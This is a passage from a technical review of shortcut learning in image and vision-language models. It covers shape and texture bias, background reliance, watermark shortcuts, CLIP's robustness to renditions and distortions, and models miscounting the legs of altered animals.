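Choices made after pretraining had larger effects. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the shape bias of ViT-B/32 from 57.5% to 40.1%, while fine-tuning on the same images with CLIP's method of matching images with text left it at 56.1%. Fine-tuning at a higher image resolution also lowered shape bias in all seven pairs that Tu and colleagues compared, including a drop from 51% to 42% for ViT-H/14. The higher resolution slightly improved accuracy on ordinary photographs but reduced it on stylized ones, where texture is misleading. A developer who raises resolution along with model size could therefore see shape bias fall and wrongly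 attribute the drop to the extra parameters.

### What the shape-bias ratio hides

All these figures depend on a ratio, so they don't show how well a model recognizes either shapes or textures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as for a model that recognizes 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. A higher shape bias may therefore mean that a model has become better at recognizing shapes, or only that it has become worse at recognizing textures.

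In Kim and colleagues' data, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22% on the cue-conflict images, compared with 74% for a ResNet-50 trained to withstand strong, deliberately misleading changes to its input. But when they tested each cue separately, the second network was worse than the first at recognizing both shapes and textures.

The shapes in the test images are also easier to recognize than the textures. Volunteers could name the shape in 78% of the images but the texture in only 42%, and some textures carry traces of their source object's outline. Scoring is usually limited to a preselected set of classes, which can also affect the result. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second for an image with a cat's shape, and rabbit is not on the list, the network gets credit for recognizing the cat. Across the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues examined, accuracy with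 all 1,000 ImageNet classes allowed averaged 4% for shape and 21% for texture. With the restricted list, it averaged 20% and 30%. Shape's share of the combined accuracy therefore rises from 16% to 40% without any change in the networks.

Kim and colleagues therefore built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which shows the two cues in separate images. The shape images show an object's contours in white on black. The texture images are made of shuffled patches cut from the inside of an object. The dataset has ten classes that people recognize mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Volunteers named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. A model's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank it gives the correct class among all its classes, so a model that always ranks the correct class first scores 1.

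We can use the separate scores to look for redistribution directly. Kim and colleagues list several families of ImageNet-trained networks whose members differ mainly in size. The table compares the smallest and largest member of each family.

| Family | Members compared | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG (convolutional) | 11 and 19 layers | 0.45 → 0.61 | 0.74 → 0.62 |
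| ResNet (convolutional) | 18 and 152 layers | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.57 → 0.52 |
| ViT (transformer) | S and B | 0.75 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.64 |
| Swin (transformer) | S and B | 0.77 → 0.80 | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| CMT (transformer with convolutions) | S and B | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.61 → 0.62 |

As the convolutional networks got deeper, they became more sensitive to one cue and less sensitive to the other. The transformers did not follow this pattern. One family became slightly less sensitive to both shape and texture, one became more sensitive to shape with no change for texture, and one became more sensitive to both. Kim and colleagues link the exchange in convolutional networks to the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence a single unit. Networks with a wide receptive field were more sensitive to shape, and those with a narrow one to texture. Extra layers usually widen the receptive field,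 though other design choices can too. A transformer can relate distant patches of the image from its first layer. The exchange therefore seems to come from how convolutional networks grow, and it gives little reason to expect the same from larger transformers.

Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP and three of DINOv2, a model family that Meta trained on images without labels or captions. They froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its output. All six models were more sensitive to shape than to texture, although the older cue-conflict test had shown no clear shape preference in the OpenCLIP models. Sensitivity to both cues rose with ImageNet accuracy, so the more accurate models were better at using both shape and texture and had not shifted from one to the other.

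Three models per family is a small sample. The new test also never shows shape and texture together, as the old one did, so it measures which cues a model can use, not which it follows when they conflict. A model might recognize contours perfectly and still go by texture in a photograph that has both. Kim and colleagues also validated the test by checking that it gave the results they expected from training methods meant to encourage reliance on shape, which may be somewhat circular. The 87% for ViT-22B is therefore still some evidence of how that model resolves conflicts, but it can't show that the model recognizes shapes better than its predecessors unless we also know how its shape and texture accuracy changed.

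Texture is also an awkward example of a shortcut, because people rely heavily on surface pattern to recognise things like strawberries and cheetahs, and a model that ignored it would do worse. A model that switches from texture to shape has often moved closer to the core feature. A shift away from texture supports the pessimistic argument only if the model comes to rely more on another shortcut.

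### Animals in unusual places

The background is less ambiguous, since a polar bear on grass is still a polar bear. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang et al., 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test set that varies the background behind each kind of animal. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it contains iNaturalist photographs of 45 kinds of animal, split into a common group with typical backgrounds and an uncommon group with atypical ones. Earlier background tests mostly targeted shortcuts that ImageNet models learn. Wang and colleagues instead chose backgrounds by looking for drops in a CLIP model's accuracy, and they found similar drops across CLIP models with different designs and training data.

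They also found that larger models and higher-quality training data reduced the problem. This counts against simple redistribution, at least for backgrounds. The amount of data appears to matter less than its kind. After adjusting for overall accuracy, Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs had the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses, while models trained on OpenAI's data had a different one. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs depended more on the background in Waterbirds than a modified model trained on 12 million did.

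In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) dispute that CounterAnimal measures background reliance at all. Besides background, the two groups of photographs may differ in the animals' pose, distance from the camera, or how much of the animal is visible. In some classes, such as flamingos, the poses differ noticeably. To find out what caused each mistake, they built a method that traces a prediction to regions of the image. It groups patches that the model represents similarly into clusters, such as "water" or "bird". It then blocks the model from using each cluster in turn and records how much the match between image and class name weakens. The method labels a mistake as background-driven if the regions that mattered most lie mainly outside the animal.

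CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the common group and 46.6% of the uncommon group, but by this measure the background accounted for only 6.23% of the mistakes in the first group and 7.26% in the second. Those mistakes make up about 2.0% and 3.4% of each group's photographs, so they explain roughly 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates between the groups. In most of the other mistakes, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

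This probably understates the role of the background, however. Suppose a model identifies a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, partly from the bird and partly from the water. If the bird is on a lawn, the model lacks the second cue and may choose a similar species. The method would attribute that prediction to the bird and count the mistake as a confusion between species, although the missing water caused it. Agarwal and colleagues themselves show a correct identification of a water ouzel that depended on the surrounding water. Their analysis establishes that CounterAnimal's accuracy gap has several causes, but not that the background contributes only a tenth of it.

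### Changing only the background

A cleaner test is to keep the animal and replace everything around it. Agarwal and colleagues did this in a dataset called COVAR. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, from a snowy landscape to a living room. Most of the resulting 33,000 images were new combinations of a familiar object and a familiar place. The researchers then made versions in which the object was smaller, turned, flipped, shifted or seen from another side, bringing the total to 396,000 images.

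CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy fell by an average of about 24 points on new backgrounds, with losses ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Backgrounds caused 15.6% of all mistakes, more than twice the share in CounterAnimal. Some associations were easy to recognize, such as CLIP's tendency to label any object against a railway track a "locomotive" or "bullet train."

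Agarwal and colleagues ran the same test on 18 CLIP-style models. The next table shows those that can be compared by size with the same training dataset and image resolution. The last column is each model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that came from the background.

| Training data | Model | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Share of errors due to background | Background errors as share of all images |
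|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data | ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| OpenAI's data | ViT-L/14 | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% |
| DataComp-1B | ViT-B/16 | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| DataComp-1B | ViT-L/14 | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| LAION-2B | ViT-L/14 | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| LAION-2B | ViT-H/14 | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% |
| LAION-2B | ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |

The larger models in every family were more accurate, almost entirely because they made fewer errors unrelated to the background. As the LAION models grew, their error rate fell from 40.3% to 38.4%, while the share of images they got wrong because of the background stayed between 6.5% and 6.8%. Background errors made up a slightly larger share of bigG's errors than of ViT-L's because bigG made about as many of them and fewer errors of other kinds. The larger share therefore doesn't show that bigG relied more on backgrounds.

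When the object fills less of the frame, the result changes slightly, and larger models rely on the background somewhat less than smaller ones. The background is then the more available cue, in Hermann and colleagues' sense, and background errors increase sharply in every model. The same calculation on these images gives 24.8% for LAION's ViT-L and 21.7% for bigG. The figure is also lower for the larger model with OpenAI's data (21.6%, against 25.4% for the smaller one) and with DataComp (20.4% against 22.2%).

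Agarwal and colleagues attribute background reliance more to the quality of the training data than to size, and they cite DataComp as an example of curated data that reduces it. Their figures only partly support this. For ViT-L/14 models on new backgrounds, the background's share of errors was slightly lower with DataComp (15.7%) than with LAION (16.9%) or OpenAI's data (17.1%). For ViT-B/32, it was higher with DataComp (23.6%) than with OpenAI's data (14.0%), though these two models also differed in image resolution. Finer patches were associated with fewer background errors in the DataComp models but not in OpenAI's.

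In the edited images, the image generator can also leave odd edges or lighting around an object, and a model may fail because of those flaws rather than the new setting. The results also depend on the same method of assigning causes, which may undercount background effects. If it undercounts them equally in small and large models, the comparison across sizes is still useful.

### False matches and written words

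*From What to How* (2025) tests for shortcuts with images that contain a cue that usually accompanies an object, but not the object itself. For the class "hummingbird", such an image might show a garden feeder with no bird. The study breaks CLIP's output into components and flags those that raise a class's score more than expected. People then inspected what each component responded to, which uncovered over 220 failures. The study added 50 shortcuts that other researchers had already found in ImageNet classes.

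Larger CLIP models were consistently more likely to score a random genuine image of the class above a random distractor. This is the clearest evidence that larger models rely less on shortcuts, because it covers many shortcuts at once. But the larger models were also better at telling genuine images from ordinary images of unrelated classes, so some of the improvement may reflect better recognition in general rather than less reliance on feeders or other accompanying objects.

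The same study found something closer to redistribution, though between training methods rather than sizes. It compared CLIP with linear classifiers, which learn a fixed set of classes from labelled images. CLIP was less prone to visual shortcuts but did much worse when an image contained written words or when a class name was ambiguous, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Training on captions encourages a model to read the text in pictures, because that text often appears in the caption. A photograph of an object with another object's name written on it can then mislead the model, but would hardly affect a classifier that had never learned to read.

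Users can correct part of this without retraining, because the cue a CLIP model follows depends partly on how they describe the classes. The study found that more detailed descriptions made CLIP more robust, particularly against words written in the image, though the gain varied by type of failure. A description such as "a crane, a tall wading bird" removes an ambiguity in the class name that better vision could not resolve.

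Multimodal assistants pass the output of an image network to a language model, which adds another stage at which this can happen. Tu and colleagues compared CLIP with LLaVA, an assistant built on CLIP-style image networks, using generated images with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. LLaVA did better in the categories that were hard for CLIP alone, and stronger language models increased the advantage. A weakness measured in an image network may therefore be smaller in the assistant built on it. However, these are early assistants, and the comparison measured accuracy, not how much the system relied on each cue.

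### When suppressing one shortcut exposes another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) addressed the redistribution question most directly in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, though they studied deliberate corrections rather than scale. They argue that most research on shortcuts assumes there is only one, so they built a dataset, UrbanCars, with two. Each picture shows a car against a background, with a second object to the right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the second object, which might be a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. Both match in about 90% of the pictures, and both mislead in only 0.25%.

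Li and colleagues measure how far accuracy drops when only the background is unusual, when only the object is unusual, and when both are. They found that many methods for removing one shortcut, even methods designed specifically to combat shortcuts, widened the drop for the other, a pattern they compare to Whac-A-Mole. They propose training on images altered in several ways to address all the known shortcuts together, but this requires knowing in advance what kinds of shortcut are present.

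For natural images, Li and colleagues used a shortcut they had discovered in ImageNet. Many of its training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently because packaging firms had stamped their pictures, but none of the carton photographs in the validation set has one. When they added a similar watermark to the whole validation set, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

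They repeated this with larger models and broader data, which makes it possible to compare the two kinds of scale:

| Model | Training data | Change in overall accuracy | Change in carton accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | −6.2 | +34 |
| ViT-H/14 (MAE) | ImageNet | −3.5 | +30 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million pairs | −4.9 | +12 |
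| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | −3.6 | +16 |

The middle rows show transformers trained only on ImageNet, although the largest used a different training method. The watermark reduced overall accuracy less in the larger models, but it helped them identify cartons almost as much as it helped the smaller ones. It helped the CLIP models, which had larger and broader training data, less than half as much. Broader data thus seems to have weakened the link between watermark and carton, while greater model size had not.

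Large-scale pretraining did not break the link between watermarks and cartons. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, so the shortcut is present across the web and not just in one carelessly assembled dataset. The increase from 12 to 16 points between the two CLIP models is weak evidence that the shortcut grows with scale, because ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class and the difference amounts to two of them.

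Fine-tuning can bring back the link between the watermark and cartons. Li and colleagues tested another ViT-H/14, pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. The watermark raised carton accuracy by 8 points with a simple classifier on top of the frozen network, and by 18 points after they fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet, which contains the watermarked cartons. Park and colleagues saw the same danger in their small networks.

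Their results are mixed on whether a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images, which make texture useless, relies more on the watermark than the ordinary network does. The watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary network, which fits the whac-a-mole pattern. But two other measures suggest it relied less on the watermark. Adding the watermark reduced its overall accuracy by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary network, and raised its average probability of answering "carton" by less.

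### Why a wider gap need not mean more reliance

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers a theory of how these contradictory signs can arise. It concerns a simple linear classifier that combines one core feature with several shortcuts, all independent of one another once the label is fixed. Each cue has a salience, the logarithm of the odds that it agrees with the label. When the core feature is intact, the classifier gets an image right if

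s_core + (saliences of shortcuts that agree) − (saliences of shortcuts that mislead) > 0.

The two UrbanCars shortcuts are each right 95% of the time, so each has a salience of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. If the core feature is harder to read and is right only 80% of the time (an invented figure), its salience is 1.39. For a city car on a country road with a fire hydrant beside it, the hydrant cancels out the misleading road. The sum is 1.39 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 1.39, so the classifier is right.

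Suppose developers then train the classifier to ignore the second object. The sum becomes 1.39 − 2.94 = −1.55, and the classifier gets the same picture wrong. Its weight on the background has not changed, but its accuracy on unusual backgrounds drops sharply because it has lost another shortcut that happened to favor the correct label. This drop would be misread on a benchmark as greater reliance on the background.

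The worst case also improves. When both shortcuts mislead, the sum rises from −4.50 to −1.55, and it becomes positive once training removes the background as well. Alavi proves that in this model, removing further shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can harm particular groups. A classifier that has learned the core feature well can still be safe with a few shortcuts, as long as the core feature outweighs them.

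Networks that learn their own features may behave differently from this classifier, and real cues are seldom independent. Still, Alavi's experiments with deep networks on images with several artificial shortcuts showed losses in the groups the theory predicts. In simulations of the linear model where only half of the training data discouraged the shortcut, about a third of the predicted losses occurred. Web data are more like the data in those simulations, since most shortcuts sometimes fail in them but none is removed entirely.

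Shortcuts can also interfere with each other. *MiMu* (2025) reports that when a strong and a weak shortcut were both present, performance often fell between the results for each alone. It suggests that the weak one may draw some reliance away from the strong one, but does not settle how the two interact. All of this makes it risky to infer a change in reliance from a change in a single accuracy gap.

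### Redistribution or reduction

The measurements fit an uneven reduction in shortcut reliance better than a shift from one shortcut to another. Larger CLIP models rejected distractors more often, and larger ImageNet transformers lost less overall accuracy to a watermark. For ordinary-sized objects on new backgrounds, model size barely changed the rate of background errors. The exchanges of one cue for another came from other sources. Deeper convolutional networks relied less on texture and more on shape, which is often the better cue. CLIP learned from captions to read misleading words, and deliberately correcting one shortcut exposed a second.

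This supports the optimist less than it may seem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that such tests confirm only that a model avoids known shortcuts, and that removing those can lead it to others that nobody has identified. The watermark was an unidentified shortcut until 2023, even though it was in the field's most heavily studied image dataset. Still, none of these comparisons shows that scale itself moves reliance from one shortcut to another. That would take a series of models in which one shortcut measurably weakens and another strengthens as size alone increases. The comparisons also mostly cover image networks from 2025 or earlier, so they don't establish how today's multimodal systems divide their reliance among cues.

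## Whether robustness gained from broad data extends to new conditions

If broad training data corrects shortcuts, a model trained on it should keep working on images unlike any it has seen. This is hard to test because a web dataset leaves out few kinds of image. Most robustness tests were created when researchers trained on ImageNet, and they use images that ImageNet mostly lacks, such as sketches. A model trained on the web has already seen many drawings. If it does well on sketches, it may have learned to recognize objects in any style, or it may just have been trained on similar images.

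### Accuracy beyond what ImageNet predicts

Most of this research uses the same few alternative test sets for the ImageNet classes. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions. ObjectNet shows everyday objects against random backgrounds and from odd angles.

Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on these sets too, so a higher score on sketches may only reflect better recognition in general. Effective robustness corrects for this. Researchers take many ImageNet-trained models, record each one's accuracy on ordinary and on shifted images, and fit a function β that predicts the second from the first. The effective robustness of a new model f is then

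ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f)).

For example, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, trained a CLIP model that classified 68.3% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. An older, ImageNet-trained model with that accuracy would be expected to get about 14% of ImageNet-Sketch right. The CLIP model got 44.8%, and this advantage of about 31 points is its effective robustness on sketches. It still misclassified more than half of the sketches, so a model can have high effective robustness and be unreliable.

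*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet-trained models lost about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lost about 6. Before CLIP, years of work on training methods had not produced a comparable improvement in robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

The advantage was uneven, however. Tu and colleagues calculated effective robustness separately for ten ways an ImageNet photograph can be unusual. CLIP models did better than other models of similar overall accuracy on six of them, including unusual colours, textures and object sizes. They did worse when the object was in an unusual pose or only partly visible. They had no particular advantage on unusual backgrounds, which fits the persistent background errors in larger CLIP models.

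### What produced the gains

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so Fang and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes. They could rule out dataset size because earlier experiments had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy on ordinary and shifted images together, leaving effective robustness unchanged. OpenAI's tests had also shown that model size and architecture made no difference to CLIP's effective robustness. Larger models and models trained on more data of the same kind do recognize more sketches, but the improvement is only about what their higher accuracy on ordinary images predicts.

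Language was another candidate, since a caption contains more information about a picture than a class label does. To test whether language helps, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They trained one model on the images with their captions and another on the same images with class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the language half of the trained CLIP model improved accuracy but added no effective robustness.

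They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the broad images and removing nearly all the language. They used YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP gains effective robustness. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. This model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

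CLIP's training objective, which pulls the representations of matching items together and pushes others apart, did not explain the gains, since networks trained with objectives of this type on ImageNet alone showed little or no effective robustness. The wording of the class descriptions did not explain them either. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate. A model that guesses at random does equally badly on every test set, so its accuracy does not drop between them, and mixing random guesses into a good model's answers produces the same apparent gain.

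Fang and colleagues conclude that the choice of training images almost entirely determines CLIP's robustness, and they attribute the benefit to more diverse images. But their experiments compared whole datasets, which differ both in how varied they are and in how many of their images resemble the test images. A model could learn features that work everywhere from more varied images, but if the benefit came from resemblance, the test conditions were just no longer new to the model.

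### Removing look-alikes and removing whole styles

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the second explanation. They measured how similar two images were by comparing their representations in a CLIP model. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognized up to 69% of the sketches that had a near duplicate in its training data, but only 35% of the sketches least similar to any training image.

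This correlation doesn't prove that the look-alikes caused the high scores, since common kinds of sketch may also be easier to recognize. The team therefore removed the look-alikes and retrained CLIP. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that was even more similar to the sketch. ImageNet's pictures stayed in the training set. The new training set was exactly as far from the test sketches as ImageNet is, but had nearly 200 million images instead of 1.3 million.

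The deletion removed 8.3 million pictures, about 4% of the total. Accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. The model trained on the remaining pictures is the one in the worked example above, with an effective robustness of about 31 points. The model trained before the deletion had about 36, so close look-alikes accounted for only 5 of those points. A similar deletion for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP had learned more general features because its data was large and varied.

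This is good evidence against the idea that CLIP merely recalls near copies of the test images. But the deletion only removed pictures that closely resembled a test image. If the test set had a sketch of a dog, the deletion removed the most similar dog sketches but left sketches of cats, chairs and lorries, so the model still trained on plenty of drawings.

A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) described removing the whole style. The researchers hand-labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep the fine texture of real surfaces, whereas renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, have flat or simplified textures. A classifier trained on most of these labels then sorted the rest of LAION. At a strict threshold where 98% of its "natural" labels were correct on a validation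 set, it identified 57 million natural images. It also identified 16 million renditions. Using the classifier, the researchers found that at least 6.4% of the images in a dataset from the 2023 study were still renditions after the deletions for all the test sets.

The team trained the same small CLIP architecture, ViT-B/32, on three sets of 57 million images. They then removed images in the wrong style from the standard test sets and tested the models on the remaining images.

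| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained with them, though slightly more accurate on natural images. Most of the effective robustness that CLIP usually shows on sketches and art disappeared. The proportional loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding natural images did not make up for the missing renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new styles.

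That claim is too strong for the paper's data. The photographs-only model still recognized 17.8% of the renditions, far above chance with hundreds of classes. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Training on photographs therefore improves recognition of renditions, but training on a moderate number of renditions improves it much faster.

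The results of the two studies are compatible because the studies removed different things from the training data. In the 2023 study, the model had to recognize a dog in a drawing after seeing dogs in photographs and other things in drawings. This was close to a test of a new combination of familiar object and familiar style, but not a pure one, because some dog sketches probably remained in the data. In the 2024 study, the training data contained no known drawings, so the style itself was new. Web-trained CLIP did well on the first test and poorly on the second.

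The comparison fits the optimist's account, in which broad data corrects a shortcut. The shortcut here is texture, which renditions flatten or simplify. The random LAION sample was enough even though renditions made up only an estimated 8–14% of it. But the team did not measure which cues its models used.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

Another way to find new conditions is to invent them. Researchers used to test robustness with ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise, bad weather and compression flaws to photographs. As Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out, all of these are common on the web, and recent models do so well on ImageNet-C that it no longer separates them clearly. They therefore designed six distortions that they expected to be rare even in web data:

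- mosaics built from small unrelated photographs
- "glitched" images with displaced strips and colours
- images redrawn as short, bent vertical lines
- a clutter of geometric shapes on top of the object
- a covering of small patches, or "stickers", cut from other photographs
- a checkerboard of very bright and very dark squares

Each distortion has five strengths, and the strongest is meant to reduce either people or a standard model to guessing. The task is to put each image into one of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat or chair, so guesses are right about 6% of the time. Nineteen people did the same task in a laboratory, seeing each image for 2.5 seconds.

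The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. The first column covers all six distortions.

| Model or observer | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Checkerboard | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, a large vision transformer | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 53.4 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 57.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 88.2 | 24.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 36.4 | 36.8 | 35.8 | 54.0 | 19.2 |
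| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 36.5 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 29.1 |

These figures support the optimistic view in one respect. The best models did better overall than the best person on kinds of images that were probably rare in their training data. A few years earlier, people were far ahead on such tests. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that models have become better at handling unexpected input, and have not just seen more kinds of distortion.

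Larger models did better too. The clearest comparison is between two versions of BEiT-v2, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet images. Both have the same patch width and image resolution, but the larger one scored 47.7% and the smaller one 42.2%, and the larger one did better on all six distortions. For these conditions, more parameters helped without broader data. The two CLIP models in the table also share their pretraining data, but they differ in patch width and resolution, so size may not explain all of the 21-point gap between them. EVA-G's high score doesn't show what broader data contributed, because its developers used a different training method, in which the network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image.

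The models' lead over people comes mostly from the checkerboard, the geometric shapes and the stickers, where they were far ahead. On the mosaics and the glitched images, the best person did slightly better than every model. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that some models recognize the class from bits of background that remain visible. The background was still the original one, so this shortcut led to the right answer. A model can therefore get a high robustness score by using a shortcut that the distortion left intact. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were wrong on the sticker images, they had typically named something shown on a sticker.

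People and models also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured how much human and model errors fell on the same images, on a scale where 0 means the overlap expected by chance and 1 means complete overlap. No model scored much above 0.4.

The team then fine-tuned the CLIP ViT-H/14 model on 336,000 training images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, and from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched images. The distorted images therefore contained enough information, but the model had been unable to use it before fine-tuning. As with drawings, models handle a new condition well once it is in the training data. But developers can only add conditions that someone has thought of, and the fine-tuning doesn't show that the model would do better on a seventh distortion.

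It is also uncertain how new the six distortions were, since photo mosaics and glitch art exist online. Li and colleagues compared image features statistically and showed that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is. They also cite the models' lower accuracy, but that is weaker evidence because some of the images are hard. The average person got fewer than half of them right.

### Animals with an extra leg

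Distorted pictures are hard for people as well. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) instead used clear pictures of well-known subjects with one detail changed, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. They asked models to count the legs or stripes. Other subjects included flags, chessboards and optical illusions. People checked every edited image and rejected the unclear ones.

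The five models were vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but their average accuracy on the altered pictures was 17.05%. When an animal had an extra leg, they counted the legs correctly for 1.01% of the birds and 2.50% of the mammals. Across all subjects, 75.7% of the answers about the altered pictures would have been correct for the unaltered versions.

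In this test, the visible legs are the core feature and the species is the shortcut. Unlike grass behind a cow, this shortcut doesn't come from a narrow collection of pictures. Almost every chicken pictured on the web has two legs, and web text also describes chickens as two-legged. Adding more varied pictures of chickens would reinforce the link between species and leg count rather than break it. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *Spuriosity Rankings* that more data would leave shortcuts just as correlated with the labels as before.

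A model that says a three-legged chicken has two legs may be answering sensibly if the picture is blurred. Suppose, for illustration, that only one chicken picture in 10,000 shows three legs. A careful observer should then answer "three" only if the visual evidence is at least about 10,000 times more likely with three legs than with two, and a blurred picture would not provide evidence that strong. This defense fails if the picture is clear enough to settle the count, or if someone has warned the model that the pictures may be unusual.

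*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions with newer models. It used 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal version and one with a different number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Most of the numbers were small, because models also miscount large groups of ordinary objects. The majority vote of 25 people, who saw each picture for a few seconds, was right for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones, so the visual evidence was clear.

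Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. They gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4%, so 77% of the errors matched the answer a model would give without counting. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. The open-weight model Gemma-4-31B scored highest on the altered pictures, at 64.6%.

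When Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw, accuracy on altered images rose by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Sensible caution about rare events can't explain the remaining errors. The models also missed removed parts more often than added ones, giving the usual number for about two thirds of the images with parts removed and 22–36% of those with parts added.

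The two studies used different pictures and questions, so the rise from 17% to about 50% doesn't measure progress between 2025 and 2026. Within families of open-weight models, larger versions generally did better on the altered pictures and gave the usual number less often, but larger Gemma-3 models did worse. The two commercial models are presumably larger than the open ones, yet both scored below the best open model. Greater size seems to reduce reliance on this shortcut in most families but not eliminate it.

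### Whether reasoning or closer looking removes the error

Models that reason before answering can still miss details like the third leg. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, three of the five models reasoned first, and the best of them, o4-mini, scored only 20.25%. On a subset of the questions, average accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell as it grew longer still. Longer reasoning may not have caused the fall, because models may reason longest about the questions they find hardest. Vo and colleagues also found that the models used their image tools too little, apparently because they were already confident of the wrong answer.

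Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off for their main comparison, so the figures for GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 do not show those models at their best. When they turned it on for four open-weight models from two families, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by an average of 3.8 points. The strongest systems of 2026 are much larger than these four and might gain more.

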